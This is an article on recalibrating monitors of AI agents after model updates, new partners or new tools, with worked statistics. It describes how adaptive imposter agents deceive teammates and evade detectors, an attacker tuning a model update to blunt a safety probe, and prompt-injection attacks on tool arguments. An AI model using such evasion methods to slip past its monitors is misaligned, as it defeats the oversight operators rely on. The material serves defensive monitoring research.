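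An average over models can hide a bad result for one of them. In *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents*, Cao (2026) examined a predictor that uses the first steps of a coding agent's run to predict success or failure, and stops the run once its calibrated confidence in either outcome reaches 95%. Cao trained the predictor on nine agents and tested it on a tenth, repeating this until each of the ten had been the one left out of training.

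The predictor's average confidence in success was 2 percentage points above the actual success rate over all ten agents, but 19 points above it for the agent built on GPT-5 mini. The predictor stopped 235 of that agent's runs as successes, and about 51 of them had failed. Part of the gap arose because GPT-5 mini succeeds less often than the agents in the training data. Correcting for this reduced the gap to 14 points, but Cao's correction used the true outcomes, which an operator with a new agent wouldn't have yet.

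Cao then trained predictors on eight agents and tested each on the two left out, so that differences in training couldn't explain differences between the two agents' results. The typical gap between the two was small, at 1.8 points for predicted successes and 3.9 for predicted failures. Two errors persisted whichever other agent was left out. One was 14 points, on predicted successes for GPT-5 mini, and the other was 11 points, on predicted failures for Claude Opus 4.6. Neither error showed up clearly on a second benchmark, where the predictor was never confident enough to predict a success for GPT-5 mini. The errors may therefore depend on the combination of agent and tasks rather than on the agent alone. A monitor's good record on nine models is encouraging, but an operator still needs to test it on the tenth.

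That test requires new episodes. If the updated purchasing agent looks up every price twice, the old episodes still contain only single lookups, so scoring them again will reproduce the old false-positive rate. The operator has to run the new model on stored requests, either in a simulated shop or alongside the old agent but without permission to pay, and have someone check that the resulting episodes are benign. The new model needs as many benign episodes as the original baseline did. In Dubey's experiment, healthy runs of the new model also made the monitor much better at ranking runs, so the new episodes can be useful for far more than setting a threshold. The operator should first use some of them to rebuild the score, then use a separate group to set the threshold.

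### When the signal is weaker

Sometimes harmful cases look more like benign ones on the new model. The Mistral update is a mild example. On Shire and Kim's second dataset, detection at a true 1% false-positive rate fell from 71% to 63%, although AUROC dropped by only 0.004. Changing the threshold can't recover those eight points without causing more false alarms.

An update can also weaken detection of a single kind of harm. Shire and Kim simulated an attacker who controls the update and trains the model so that the probe gives lower scores to one category of harmful prompt. They targeted three categories. For one of them, detection fell by at least ten percentage points at both the old threshold and a newly set one in three of five attempts with the stronger attack. Overall AUROC and the benign false-positive rate did not reveal the drop. An operator can find such a drop only by keeping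 labelled harmful prompts from every category that matters and measuring detection separately for each.

The operator can train a new probe on labelled examples from the new model to find out whether the signal is weak or has only moved. Bakker and Louizos's results include both cases. On GPT-OSS, the old mathematics probes were useless but a new one worked, so the information was there in a form that the old probes couldn't detect. On a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, a probe trained on that model to predict the right answers to trivia questions had an AUROC of only 0.682. A probe transferred from a larger model did even worse, and realigning it would not have been worthwhile because the signal was weak.

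Monitors that read an agent's written reasoning can lose their signal in the same way. If the old model wrote out its plan before sending money to an unfamiliar account, and the new one sends it without writing out a plan, the monitor has no stated plan to score. A more complex probe, a probe on another layer, or a monitor that reads the tool calls might find a usable signal. Until one does, the operator can keep the old model in service or require a person to approve the payments that the monitor used to cover.

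## Recalibrating after opponents or partners change

If a partner changes and the monitored agent merely responds, as when the purchasing agent made more counter-offers to the supplier's new sales bot, benign scores shift and the monitor raises false alarms. A baseline that accounts for the partner's behaviour can prevent them. If an adversary adopts a new strategy, benign scores stay the same, but harmful cases may start to score like benign ones. Detecting the new strategy usually requires examples of it.

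### An unchanged agent with a new partner

The false alarms can arise in a simple game, the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. A player scores more by defecting, whatever the other player does, but both score more if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose the monitored agent cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's previous move in every later round. If the partner defects at random in 2% of rounds, the agent also defects in about 2%.

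The monitor counts the agent's defections and raises an alarm if there are five or more in 50 rounds. Then the agent gets a new partner that defects in 20% of rounds.

| | Old partner | New partner |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's overall defection rate | 2% | 20% |
| Agent's defection rate after the partner cooperated | 0% | 0% |
| Agent's defection rate after the partner defected | 100% | 100% |
| 50-round stretches that raise an alarm | 0.3% | 98% |

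The monitor now raises an alarm on nearly every stretch, although the agent follows exactly the same rule as before. A monitor that tracks the two middle rows would see no change. The overall rate mixes the partner's behaviour with the agent's:

$$P(\text{defect}) = \sum_{c} P(c)\, P(\text{defect} \mid c),$$

where $c$ is the partner's last move. The new partner changed $P(c)$, while the agent's policy determines $P(\text{defect} \mid c)$. A *conditioned baseline* stores the second factor, so it describes how the agent responds to each situation instead of how often it does something overall.

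The overall defection rate can also hide a real change in the agent. Suppose the old partner defected in 20% of rounds and the new one defects in 2%. At the same time, someone tampers with the agent so that it defects in 18% of the rounds after its partner cooperated. Its overall rate is $0.02 + 0.98 \times 0.18$, or 19.6%, which looks normal, but its defection rate after cooperation has risen from 0% to 18%.

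The overall defection rate can jump even if the partner's policy doesn't change. If both players copy each other's last move and one defects by mistake, the other retaliates in the next round, the first retaliates in the round after that, and so on. Each then defects in half the rounds until another mistake breaks the pattern. A conditioned monitor would correctly record a single departure from the rule.

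For the purchasing agent, the operator could record the supplier's opening price and compare the number of counter-offers only with orders that opened at a similar price. The operator should condition on something the co-player chose before the agent acted, because the agent's own misconduct can affect the supplier's later replies. An agent that has started insulting suppliers will get more refusals, but its behaviour after a refusal may look normal when compared only with its behaviour after earlier refusals.

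A monitor that uses a conditioned baseline can also miss harm. Suppose the agent has always accepted a price once the supplier has repeated it three times, and a supplier discovers this and exploits it. The agent's responses still match its baseline while the firm overpays on every order. The operator therefore needs to check outcomes separately, for example by comparing the price paid with the list price, without adjusting for the co-player's behaviour.

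### What conditioning costs

In 1,000 rounds with the old partner, the agent faces only about 20 defections. If it copies all 20, the 95% upper bound on the share it fails to copy is still 14%. Lowering that bound to 1% takes 299 defections, all copied, or about 15,000 rounds of play. The baseline is therefore least precise for the agent's responses to defection, which become common when the partner turns hostile.

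The number of benign episodes needed grows quickly as the condition becomes more detailed. A baseline that depends on both players' moves has four possible situations if it uses only the last round and 64 if it uses the last three. If the purchasing firm has ten suppliers and sorts opening prices into four bands, it has 40 combinations. At 299 benign episodes each, it would need about 12,000 orders, which would take 23 years at ten orders a week.

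Operators can reduce this burden by grouping suppliers that behave alike. They can also train a model to predict the agent's next action from the supplier's messages and use the prediction error as the score. The model can apply what it learns from one supplier to others, but its predictions may be poor for a supplier unlike any in its training data. For a new supplier with few records, it's probably safer to keep the general threshold and have someone read the first orders.

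A conditioned baseline also lets the operator estimate the new false-alarm rate without new labels. Suppose the monitor flags 0.5% of benign orders when the supplier opens near its list price and 6% when it opens high. If the share of high openings rises from 8% to 40%, the overall rate goes from about 0.9% to

$$0.60 \times 0.5\% + 0.40 \times 6\% = 2.7\%.$$

This estimate assumes that the agent still responds to each kind of opening as it did before. If live traffic produces many more alarms than estimated, something besides the openings has changed.

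### Detecting that an opponent has switched

An operator who stores a baseline for each kind of partner has to know which baseline applies. Researchers were already working on a similar problem before language-model agents existed, mainly to help a game-playing agent choose its best response. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues, 2017) calls any other agent an "opponent", even a cooperative one. It describes learning among such agents as a moving-target problem, because each agent's best behaviour depends on what the others currently do.

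The survey sorts ways of coping with change into five categories: ignoring the change, forgetting old data, responding to particular types of opponent, learning models of opponents, and reasoning about what opponents believe. Some of these have close counterparts in monitoring. A monitor with a fixed baseline ignores the change, and one whose limits move with recent data forgets old data. The survey also separates smooth changes from abrupt ones. The methods below are for abrupt changes, in which an opponent switches from one fixed strategy to another.

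*Adaptive Opponent Policy Detection in Multi-Agent MDPs* (Mridul, Khan and colleagues, 2024) summarises the main early methods. MDP-CL, from 2014, learns a model of the opponent during play and compares it with the opponent's later behaviour. It discards the old model after a switch, so it has to learn a returning opponent from scratch. DriftER adds a test for drift and explores more systematically. BPR+ keeps a library of previously encountered strategies and uses its rewards to identify which one the opponent is using.

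BPR+ builds on *Bayesian policy reuse*, which Yang, Hao and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Efficient Detection and Optimal Response against Sophisticated Opponents*, explain and extend. The agent holds a belief $\beta(j)$, the probability that the opponent is using strategy $j$. After a game with result $r$, it updates the belief with Bayes' rule:

$$\beta_{\text{new}}(j) = \frac{P(r \mid j)\,\beta(j)}{\sum_{i} P(r \mid i)\,\beta(i)}.$$

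Here $P(r \mid j)$ is how often the agent's current policy gets that result against strategy $j$, which it knows from earlier games.

A monitor could use the same rule. Suppose a supplier's old bot causes long negotiations on 20% of orders and its new bot causes them on 70%. The operator starts with a 5% belief that the new bot is in use. Each long negotiation multiplies the odds by 3.5, so four in a row raise the belief to 16%, then 39%, 69% and 89%.

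A long stable period makes this method slow to detect a new bot. After 20 ordinary orders with the old bot, four of them long, the odds of the new bot fall to about one in a million. The new bot then becomes the more likely explanation only after 11 long negotiations in a row. The operator can avoid this by never letting any belief fall below a small minimum, such as 1%.

Bayes' rule also divides all the belief among known strategies, even if the opponent is using none of them. Yang and colleagues therefore add a check on the agent's recent win rate. If even the agent's best existing responses win less often than they should, it concludes that the opponent's strategy is new and starts learning a response. A check over more games is more accurate but takes longer to detect a change.

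### Running prediction error

The method from Mridul and colleagues needs only the opponent's actions, not the rewards. For each known strategy, it keeps a running error that grows when the opponent does something improbable under that strategy. If the strategy gives the observed action a probability of $p_a$, the error for that step is $1-p_a$. Even an opponent that follows the strategy exactly will produce some error by chance, so the method subtracts an allowance:

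$$d = \alpha \sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i(1-p_i) + (1-\alpha)\,\frac{n-1}{n}.$$

The sum is the average error if the opponent follows the strategy, and $(n-1)/n$ is the average error if it picks one of its $n$ actions at random. The strictness $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1. The running error can't fall below zero or rise above a threshold. When the running error for the assumed strategy reaches the threshold, the method switches to the strategy with the lowest error.

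This is essentially a cumulative sum with a ceiling. In the prisoner's dilemma, a partner that cooperates 98% of the time has an average error of 0.039 per round. With $\alpha$ at 0.9, the allowance is 0.085, so the sum tends to fall. If the partner starts defecting in 20% of rounds, the average error rises to 0.212 and the sum grows by about 0.127 per round. With a threshold of 3, detection takes roughly 24 rounds. Raising $\alpha$ to 0.99 cuts this to about 18, but the sum barely falls when nothing has changed, so chance defections are more likely to push it over the threshold.

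Some changes do not affect this error. If a partner used to choose by coin toss, every action has an error of 0.5 and the allowance is also 0.5, so the running error would stay at zero even if the partner switched to constant cooperation or constant defection. Mridul and colleagues list strategies with near-uniform choices as a problem for future work.

The method was tested in a grid game where two predators have to catch two prey. One predator switched its target every 100 steps, and the other had to infer the target from its partner's moves. An agent that used the method earned an average of 90.0 points per episode, compared with 60.1 for an agent trained by ordinary reinforcement learning against the same switching partner. The partner had only two strategies, and the agent using the method had an exact description of both, which an operator will seldom have for a supplier's bot.

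### Opponents that switch quickly

All these methods need the opponent to keep the same strategy for a while. As Mridul and colleagues point out, MDP-CL, DriftER and BPR+ assume that it does so for several episodes, because frequent switches make its behaviour look random. Yang and colleagues assume that the opponent doesn't change while their agent learns a response to a new strategy, since the learning might otherwise never converge. The running-error method works within episodes, but in its published tests the opponent switches strategies only every 100 or 200 steps.

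Fast switching can defeat a test based on recent averages. If the test covers the last 20 games and the opponent alternates between two strategies every ten games, every window contains ten games of each. The average never changes, so the test never detects a switch. In the running-error example, where detection takes about 24 rounds, a partner that switches every 20 rounds will often have switched again before the monitor has loaded the right baseline.

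If a partner switches strategies often but in stable proportions, the operator can treat the mixture as normal and collect reference episodes from all of it. With this broader baseline, the monitor may miss subtler misconduct, but the baseline won't go out of date each time the partner switches.

A monitor that chooses its baseline automatically may also misidentify a co-player and load a baseline that permits far more than the correct one. This is more serious than a game-playing agent misidentifying its opponent, which leads to a few bad moves. An attacker could imitate a supplier known for aggressive bargaining so that the monitor tolerates behaviour it would otherwise flag. Identity checks and a fixed upper limit on harmful outcomes would reduce the damage.

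More recent methods try to identify the harmful agent directly rather than infer an opponent's strategy. Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester (2026), in *Agent Collectives Should Not Detect Their Own Imposters*, describe several such detectors for groups of language-model agents. G-Safeguard (2025) is trained on labelled attacks to find a compromised agent in the network of messages. BlindGuard (2026) is trained only on benign networks, which makes it closer to a monitor with a benign baseline. SentinelNet (2026) is trained on artificial debates to score messages. Le Mercier and colleagues built a test in which the attacker adapts because, they say, such detectors had been tested only against fixed families of attack.

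### An imposter among four chess players

The GAMBIT benchmark uses a team of four agents that all run on the language model Gemini 3.1 Pro. The team plays chess against the engine Stockfish, set to the level of a strong human player. On each turn the agents receive four candidate moves of different quality. Each agent analyses one move, reads the others' analyses and recommends a move, and then the team votes. The engine scores positions in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn, so the researchers can measure how much a bad decision worsens the team's position.

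One agent may be an imposter. It analyses its assigned move honestly in private, then publishes a false assessment and argues for a weak move. It usually avoids the worst move, which would give it away. Ten settings determine its strategy, including its tone, the chess concept it misuses and the way it casts doubt on the best move. A search program tuned these settings over four generations, producing 240 strategies in all. Later generations had to do damage and evade detectors trained on earlier ones.

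Each setting in the table below covers 20 games, and the score is the median at the end of the game.

| Team | Median score in centipawns |
|---|---|
| One agent alone | 0 |
| Four honest agents | +198 |
| Four honest agents, warned of a possible imposter | +46.5 |
| Three honest agents and a late-generation imposter | −284.5 |
| The same, with the agents warned | +145 |
| The same, with a detector's scores shown to the agents | +30.5 |
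| The same, with a detector that silently removes suspects | +262 |

The warning helped when there was an imposter, but when there wasn't, honest agents accused each other and some concluded that they must be the imposter. They also generated 57% more reasoning text per turn. A monitor calibrated on unwarned agents could easily flag this behavior as misconduct, so an operator who changes what agents know about each other should expect to recalibrate.

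The median overstates the benefit of showing the scores to the agents. It rose by 315 centipawns, but the mean rose only from −58.9 to −28.4. Some agents also misread a low probability of being an imposter as proof that a teammate was good at chess, and joined the majority. Silent removal did much better on both measures, with a mean of +221. However, the same agent was the imposter throughout those games, whereas the imposter changed each turn in the undefended games, so the two results aren't fully comparable.

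### How the imposter escaped a word-pair classifier

An adaptive attacker can defeat a monitor almost completely. One of the simplest detectors that Le Mercier and colleagues tested counted pairs of adjacent words in an agent's recommendation. Its F1 score was about 0.99 when they tested it on the same generation of imposters it had learned from, but fell to 0.02 when they trained it on the second generation and tested it on the fourth.

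The search for better strategies had targeted those word pairs. From the third generation on, the imposter's instructions banned phrases that had given earlier imposters away and required some that honest agents often used. The fourth generation also received real messages from honest agents to imitate. A version of the classifier that used the four analyses as well as the recommendation did better across generations, but its F1 was only 0.41.

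Most of the signal remained but had changed form. A word-pair classifier trained on fourth-generation messages again reached 0.99 on that generation, now relying mostly on phrases that the imposters left out. Honest analyses averaged 18.3 word pairs typical of honest agents, compared with 0.4 in the imposters' analyses. In Duan's tests, retraining activation probes similarly recovered most of the performance they had lost after a model update. Here, though, an opponent had changed the signal on purpose and could do so again.

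### Recalibrating from 20 examples

Le Mercier and colleagues then asked how well a detector could adapt to a new strategy when given ten imposter messages and ten honest ones. Their detector is a language model with 3 billion parameters and a small classifier, the *head*, on top. It reads the four analyses and one agent's recommendation, and outputs the probability that this agent is the imposter.

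They trained it by *meta-learning*, which prepares a model to learn quickly from a few examples. In each training round, the method picks four known strategies and does the following for each:

1. It updates the head once, using ten imposter and ten honest cases of that strategy.
2. It tests the updated head on ten other imposter cases and 50 honest ones.
3. It uses the errors from that test to adjust both the head and the language model's trainable weights.

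The language model therefore learns to represent messages so that one small update to the head is effective. When a new strategy appears in deployment, the operator repeats only the first step, which takes seconds.

The researchers trained on 178 strategies from the first two generations and tested on 62 from the last two. The table shows F1 on the new strategies before adaptation and the average gain after one update on 20 examples.

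| Detector | F1 without adaptation | Gain from 20 examples | Strategies improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word pairs | 0.411 | 0.000 | 1 of 62 |
| Fixed text embeddings | 0.499 | +0.001 | 1 of 62 |
| 3-billion-parameter model, ordinary fine-tuning | 0.612 | +0.025 | 20 of 62 |
| 3-billion-parameter model, meta-learning | 0.616 | +0.193 | 43 of 62 |

The two versions of the larger model were equally good before adaptation and differed only when the opponent changed. An operator who compared only the pre-adaptation column would therefore see no reason to prefer either.

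The comparison somewhat favours meta-learning, because each detector got a single update, which is what the meta-learned one was trained for. The ordinary detector might have gained more from longer training on the same 20 examples, though overfitting would be likely with so few. When Le Mercier and colleagues tried much larger updates on the word-pair classifier, 33 strategies improved slightly and 29 collapsed, for an average loss of 0.187.

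The gains also varied widely around the average. The detector's F1 rose from zero to 0.722 on one strategy, but only from 0.036 to 0.079 on another. It could not improve on strategies that the detector already recognised perfectly, and it fell slightly on a few. Meta-learning failed outright with a smaller model of 1.2 billion parameters, which learned the task by ordinary fine-tuning but never identified an imposter after meta-learning.

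Putting labelled examples in a large model's prompt is an easier way to use them. With ten examples from earlier strategies, Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 99.6% of imposters in a separate test, compared with 86.7% for the small detector. But it flagged 6.4% of honest agents, while the small detector flagged none. At that rate, a 20-turn game with three honest agents would almost always include at least one false accusation.

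### What the live games tested

None of the live games used recalibration. The detector ran with the weights and threshold from its original training, even though the imposters' strategies were new to it. The live scores therefore measure an unadapted detector's performance, and all the evidence for adapting from 20 examples comes from stored conversations.

In the games where the agents saw the detector's scores, the unadapted detector flagged the imposter on only 34% of turns, but it wrongly flagged an honest agent only once in the 3,184 cases with no imposter present. This is a good tradeoff for a detector that removes an agent for the rest of the game, because one correct flag is enough. If each turn had an independent 34% chance of a flag, the imposter would have a 94% chance of being removed by its seventh turn.

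The real flags were less evenly spread. Under that assumption, the first flag would come after about three turns on average, but in the games with removal it took about seven. Some strategies are harder to detect on every turn, so repeated chances help less than the formula implies. The paper reports that the detector removed the imposter in 89% of games, but 20 games can't produce exactly that percentage, so the figure may come from fewer games.

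The detector also made its own baseline stale by expelling the imposter, which left three agents, whereas every conversation in its training data had four. It then removed one honest agent. An operator whose monitor can remove agents should include the reduced teams in the reference set.

Keeping the detector out of the conversation also gives an adversary less information to use when it changes its strategy. An imposter that joins a discussion about suspects learns which of its arguments gave it away, but with an external detector it learns at most that it was caught.

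### Where the examples come from

Honest examples are plentiful if the operator knows the team was not compromised at the time. The ten imposter examples are harder to get. Le Mercier and colleagues suggest using the detector's own flags, which someone will usually review anyway. Once a reviewer has confirmed an imposter, its earlier messages in the same game can also serve as examples. In the games with removal, the imposter took part in about seven decisions before it was expelled, so two games might be enough.

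This works only if the detector still catches the new strategy some of the time. Recalibration helped most on the three strategies that best evaded the detector, with gains of 0.55 to 0.72. But before recalibration, the detector's F1 on those strategies was between zero and 0.07, so it would have given a reviewer few or no flags to confirm, and the examples would have had to come from elsewhere.

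Bad results are an unreliable signal for when to investigate. Of the turns where the imposter persuaded all three teammates and the researchers could classify the damage, 86% led to a move that lost less than 30 centipawns, so most of these deceptions looked like normal play. To find a strategy that neither triggers the detector nor causes obvious losses, an operator would need to have people read a random sample of conversations, or pay a team to invent new attacks before an opponent does.

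### The base-rate trap

The 20 examples contain as many imposters as honest agents, but real traffic doesn't. A classifier calibrated on equal classes gives probabilities that are correct only when half of all cases are harmful. Suppose it gives an agent a 95% probability of being an imposter. That is odds of 19 to 1, and since the classes were equal, all of it comes from the evidence in the message. If there is actually one imposter for every 75 honest cases, the correct odds are

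$$19 \times \frac{1}{75} = 0.253,$$

which is a probability of about 20%. Four out of five agents with that score would be honest. For an even chance that the agent is an imposter, the classifier would have to report about 98.7%.

The gain of 0.193 comes from tests with one imposter for every five honest cases. Le Mercier and colleagues repeated the test with one imposter for every 75 honest cases, using the same detector and the same 20 examples.

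| Meta-learned detector, one imposter per 75 honest cases | Precision | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before recalibration | 0.819 | 0.478 |
| After recalibration | 0.361 | 0.693 |
| After recalibration and a base-rate correction | 0.746 | 0.300 |

Recalibration improved detection, but after it almost two-thirds of the flags were false. F1 fell by 0.134 on average and improved for only 9 of the 62 strategies.

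The false-positive rates behind these figures explain how the same update can look good in one test and bad in the other. The averages imply that the rate rose from roughly 0.14% to 1.6%. At 1.6%, about 89% of flags are still correct when there are five honest cases per imposter, but only 36% are correct when there are 75. The detector had failed closed, but this was barely visible in the test with few honest cases.

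The base-rate correction in the last row lowers every score by a constant. A classifier's score is usually a log-odds value, so moving from equal classes to one in 75 means subtracting $\ln 75$, or 4.32. The correction restored most of the precision but cut detection to 30%, below the 48% before recalibration.

Le Mercier and colleagues explain that the correction started from the wrong ratio. The 20 examples were balanced, but the test sets used during meta-learning had one imposter for every five honest cases, so the detector's updated head was already adjusted to that ratio. On this explanation, the right amount to subtract is $\ln(75/5)$, or 2.71. A stated 95% chance of an imposter would then correspond to about 56% in real traffic, instead of 20%. An operator who applies the textbook formula has to know which class ratio the scores reflect, and this may differ from the ratio in the examples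 used for the last update.

The researchers advise updating the head on the 20 examples and then setting the threshold separately on ordinary traffic. The conformal rule can set this threshold whatever class ratio the head has learned. The base rate still matters when choosing the target false-positive rate. With one imposter per 75 honest cases and a detection rate of 69%, the false-positive rate must be below about 0.9% for at least half of the flags to be correct.

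Confirming such a rate with 95% confidence takes at least 324 independent benign cases, far more than the ten honest examples used in the update. A 20-turn game without an imposter provides 80 honest cases, but they are not independent, because the four cases from each turn share the same analyses and turns in the same game involve similar positions. The operator should therefore collect cases from many games, and again after every update to the head.

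## Recalibrating after tasks, tools or surroundings change

When a firm connects its purchasing agent to a new payment service, or starts using it to order laboratory equipment, the model stays the same and part of the old reference set may still be valid. An order for paper from last year probably looks much like one from today. The operator can therefore give more weight to old episodes that resemble current work. This needs no new labels, but it assumes that similar episodes still get similar scores. Collecting and labeling fresh cases avoids that assumption but takes more work. The operator can also let the threshold adjust after every case. This requires no assumption about how the work has changed, but the operator has to find out whether each of the monitor's decisions was right.

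### Reweighting old episodes

Suppose the reference set holds 200 benign orders, 180 for stationery and 20 for laboratory equipment, and laboratory orders now make up half of the work. The weight of each old episode is

$$w = \frac{\text{share of its kind in current work}}{\text{share of its kind in the reference set}}.$$

Each stationery order gets a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and each laboratory order gets 0.5/0.1, or 5. The operator then sets the threshold so that the episodes above it hold at most the target share of the total weight, rather than of the episode count.

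The new threshold depends mainly on 20 laboratory orders, so it is less precise than the number 200 suggests. The *effective sample size* measures the loss:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

Equal weights would give 200, and the weights above give 72. If laboratory orders rose to 90% of the work, the figure would fall to 25. Under the weights above, each laboratory order carries 2.5% of the total weight, so with a 1% target none of them may score above the threshold.

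Reweighting is valid if only the mix of work has changed and benign orders of each kind score as they did before. If the new payment service adds a confirmation step to every laboratory order, the old laboratory scores are wrong, and weighting them more heavily increases the error. Reweighting is also useless for a kind of order missing from the reference set, because there are no scores to weight.

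### The drift term in ToolChain-CRC

In practice, work seldom divides neatly into kinds. Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *ToolChain-CRC*, describe each run of an agent by a list of numbers $z$ that summarises the request, the retrieved documents, the tool calls and the answer. An old run $i$ then gets a weight that depends on its distance $d$ from the current run or group of runs:

$$w_i = \frac{e^{-d(z_i,\,z_{\text{now}})/h}}{\sum_k e^{-d(z_k,\,z_{\text{now}})/h}}.$$

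A small $h$ concentrates the weight on the closest runs, which makes them more relevant but reduces the effective sample size.

The method scores the risk of each step between 0 and 1 and combines these scores into a run score, $1-\prod_j(1-S_j)$. Three steps with risks of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1 therefore give a run score of 0.35. The system accepts the run if this score is at or below a threshold. Otherwise it intervenes, for example by searching again or passing the case to a person. The method limits the probability that a run fails and the system accepts it, but it does not control false alarms.

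If the old and new runs are exchangeable, this risk stays within its target $a$ on average. Under drift, the guarantee becomes

$$\text{risk} \le a + L \cdot W_1,$$

with a probability of at least $1-\delta$. Here $W_1$ is the Wasserstein distance, the average distance by which one would have to move the weighted old runs to make them match the current ones. $L$ is the most that the risk can change per unit of distance. If the distance is 0.1 and $L$ is 0.25, the bound rises by 2.5 percentage points. More old data doesn't reduce this term, because it comes from the mismatch between old and current work.

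The guarantee also requires the weighted risk in the old data to be below the target by a margin of

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(m/\delta)}{2\,n_{\text{eff}}}},$$

where $m$ is the number of thresholds the operator tries. With 50 thresholds, 95% confidence and the 72 effective episodes from the purchasing example, the margin is 22 percentage points. No threshold could then meet a target of 8%, even if the old data contained no accepted failures. Bringing the margin below 8 points would take an effective sample of at least 540.

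An operator has to estimate both $L$ and $W_1$. Opoku and Banahene estimate $L$ by comparing groups of 60 old runs and taking a high percentile of the rates at which failures changed with distance. Old runs can't show how fast the risk rises with a tool that nobody had used yet. To estimate $W_1$, Opoku and Banahene take the difference between the average $z$ of the current runs and that of the weighted old runs. This difference is never larger than $W_1$ and can be much smaller. For example, if half of the orders grow and half shrink, the average may not change.

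Opoku and Banahene computed the whole margin on a shifted test stream and found a median of 0.675, against a target risk of 0.08. Such a bound gives almost no information about the actual risk. They present it as a warning that the old data no longer fit, which is a reasonable use.

The paper's most realistic test used an agent that looked up passages from a public question-answering dataset, called a counting tool when needed and checked its answers. The second half of the test made retrieval harder and added tool tasks. A threshold based only on the final answer let through failures in 35.5% of runs. Scoring the whole run without weights reduced this to 22.9%, and the full weighted method reduced it to 5.5%, which met the 8% target.

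The system met the target mainly by accepting few runs. It intervened in 86.4% of runs, so accepted failures were only 5.5% of all runs but about 40% of accepted runs. An operator who reads "risk below 8%" as the failure rate of accepted work would greatly underestimate that rate. The test was severe, with retrieval failing in 91% of the shifted runs, and the agent contained no language model. In several milder comparisons, weighting made little difference. In one, weighting and the sample-size margin together cut accepted failures from 0.4% to 0.2% of runs and raised interventions from 87.0% to 90.4%.

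### Fresh cases for each part of a tool call

A new tool also brings new inputs, some far more dangerous than others. Text from a supplier's web page may appear in the message of a payment, but it should never determine which account is paid. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) gives each argument of a tool call a role, such as target, credential, command or content, and sets a separate threshold for each role.

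The score measures how much an argument resembles untrusted text, minus how much it resembles the user's own request. A violation occurs when untrusted text changes an argument against the user's intent. For each role $r$, the method picks the most permissive threshold for which

$$\frac{(\text{violations allowed}) + 1}{n_r + 1} \le a_r,$$

where $n_r$ is the number of labelled arguments with that role and $a_r$ is the permitted violation rate.

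A single limit for all arguments would hide failures in the rare, dangerous ones. Targets made up about 12% of arguments, so an overall limit of 1% could allow a violation rate of about 8% among targets. Separate limits prevent this, but a 1% limit requires at least 99 labelled arguments per role, and the calibration sets never contained more than 22 credentials. The researchers therefore pooled credentials with targets and commands, which guarantees the average violation rate for the group but not the rate for credentials alone.

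To test thresholds on new tools, Rahman and colleagues used recorded runs from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents handle banking, office, Slack and travel tasks while attackers plant instructions in what the agents read. For each of six language models, they set thresholds on three of these areas and applied them unchanged to the fourth. The limit for targets was 2%.

| Thresholds, all unchanged | Cases within the limit | Worst violation rate | Benign arguments blocked or changed |
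|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed threshold | 14 of 24 | 5.8% | 9.3% |
| One conformal threshold | 12 of 24 | 5.0% | 38.6% |
| Fixed threshold per role | 19 of 24 | 3.8% | 33.0% |
| Conformal threshold per role | 24 of 24 | 1.5% | 42.2% |

The separate conformal thresholds held up best with unfamiliar tools, but they interfered with 42% of benign arguments, which few firms would tolerate. The original guarantee also doesn't extend to the new tools. To renew it, the operator has to label new cases and recalculate the thresholds.

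Recalibrating a threshold on fresh cases can't make the underlying score better at detecting attacks. In another test, the attacker's exact words no longer appeared in the text the agent read, and the AUROC for detecting changed targets fell from 0.76 to 0.39, worse than chance. Recalibrated thresholds still kept violations below 0.1%, but only by blocking or changing 84% of benign arguments.

The fresh sample must also contain enough attacks. The violation rate is calculated over all arguments with a given role, attacked or not. In the benchmark, attackers targeted 85% to 94% of the payment accounts, recipients and similar arguments. If they target only 1% in a real firm, a monitor that stops no attacks has a violation rate of at most 1%, so it meets a 2% limit. The operator can avoid this by calibrating on attacked arguments alone, which the method allows, though most of these will have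 to come from staged attacks.

### When recalibration is worth its cost

Labelling takes time, so an operator shouldn't recalibrate after every small change. Rahman and colleagues propose a rule based on the *total variation distance* between old and new data, the largest difference in the probability that the two distributions assign to any event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. If a threshold met its limit before the change, then afterwards

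$$\text{violation rate} \le a_r + \text{distance}.$$

This bound is too pessimistic to use for deciding when to recalibrate. When the researchers gradually added noise to the detector, fixed thresholds for each role exceeded the 2% limit once the distance reached about 0.41, while the bound at that distance was 43%. They therefore recommend rescoring recent records, estimating the distance, and recalibrating as it approaches the point where the old threshold has been seen to fail.

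The evidence for this rule is weak. The correlation between distance and violations was 0.10 for these thresholds, so distance explained about 1% of the variation. When the results were averaged at each noise level, violations stayed between 0.5% and 1.0% and never reached the limit. The 0.41 figure comes from artificial noise in one detector, so an operator shouldn't adopt it for another monitor.

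Recalibration can also make a threshold less cautious. In eight tests with new attacks or models, the old conformal thresholds for each role met the 2% limit every time. Thresholds recalibrated on part of the new data met it 97.5% of the time. The old thresholds happened to be stricter than the new conditions required, whereas recalibration sets thresholds to just meet the limit, so they sometimes exceed it. Recalibration does provide a guarantee that applies to the current work, and it may reduce needless interventions.

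A small labelled sample measures the monitor's miss rate more directly than an estimated distance does. If the monitor allows none of 149 independent attacked arguments, the operator can be 95% confident that it misses less than 2% of such attacks. If it allows several, the operator knows the threshold has to change and already has some of the data needed to change it.

### Adjusting the threshold after every case

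*Adaptive conformal inference*, which Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès introduced in 2021, doesn't wait for an operator to decide. It keeps a working rate $a_t$ and uses it in place of the target $a$ when choosing the conformal threshold. After each case, it updates the rate:

$$a_{t+1} = a_t + g\,(a - \text{err}_t).$$

For a monitor with a target false-positive rate, $\text{err}_t$ is 1 if a benign case raised an alarm and 0 if it didn't. The step size $g$ determines how fast the rate moves.

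Take a target of 0.10, a step size of 0.02 and a working rate that starts at 0.10. After a false alarm, the new rate is

$$0.10 + 0.02\,(0.10 - 1) = 0.082.$$

If the benign case raises no alarm, the new rate is

$$0.10 + 0.02\,(0.10 - 0) = 0.102.$$

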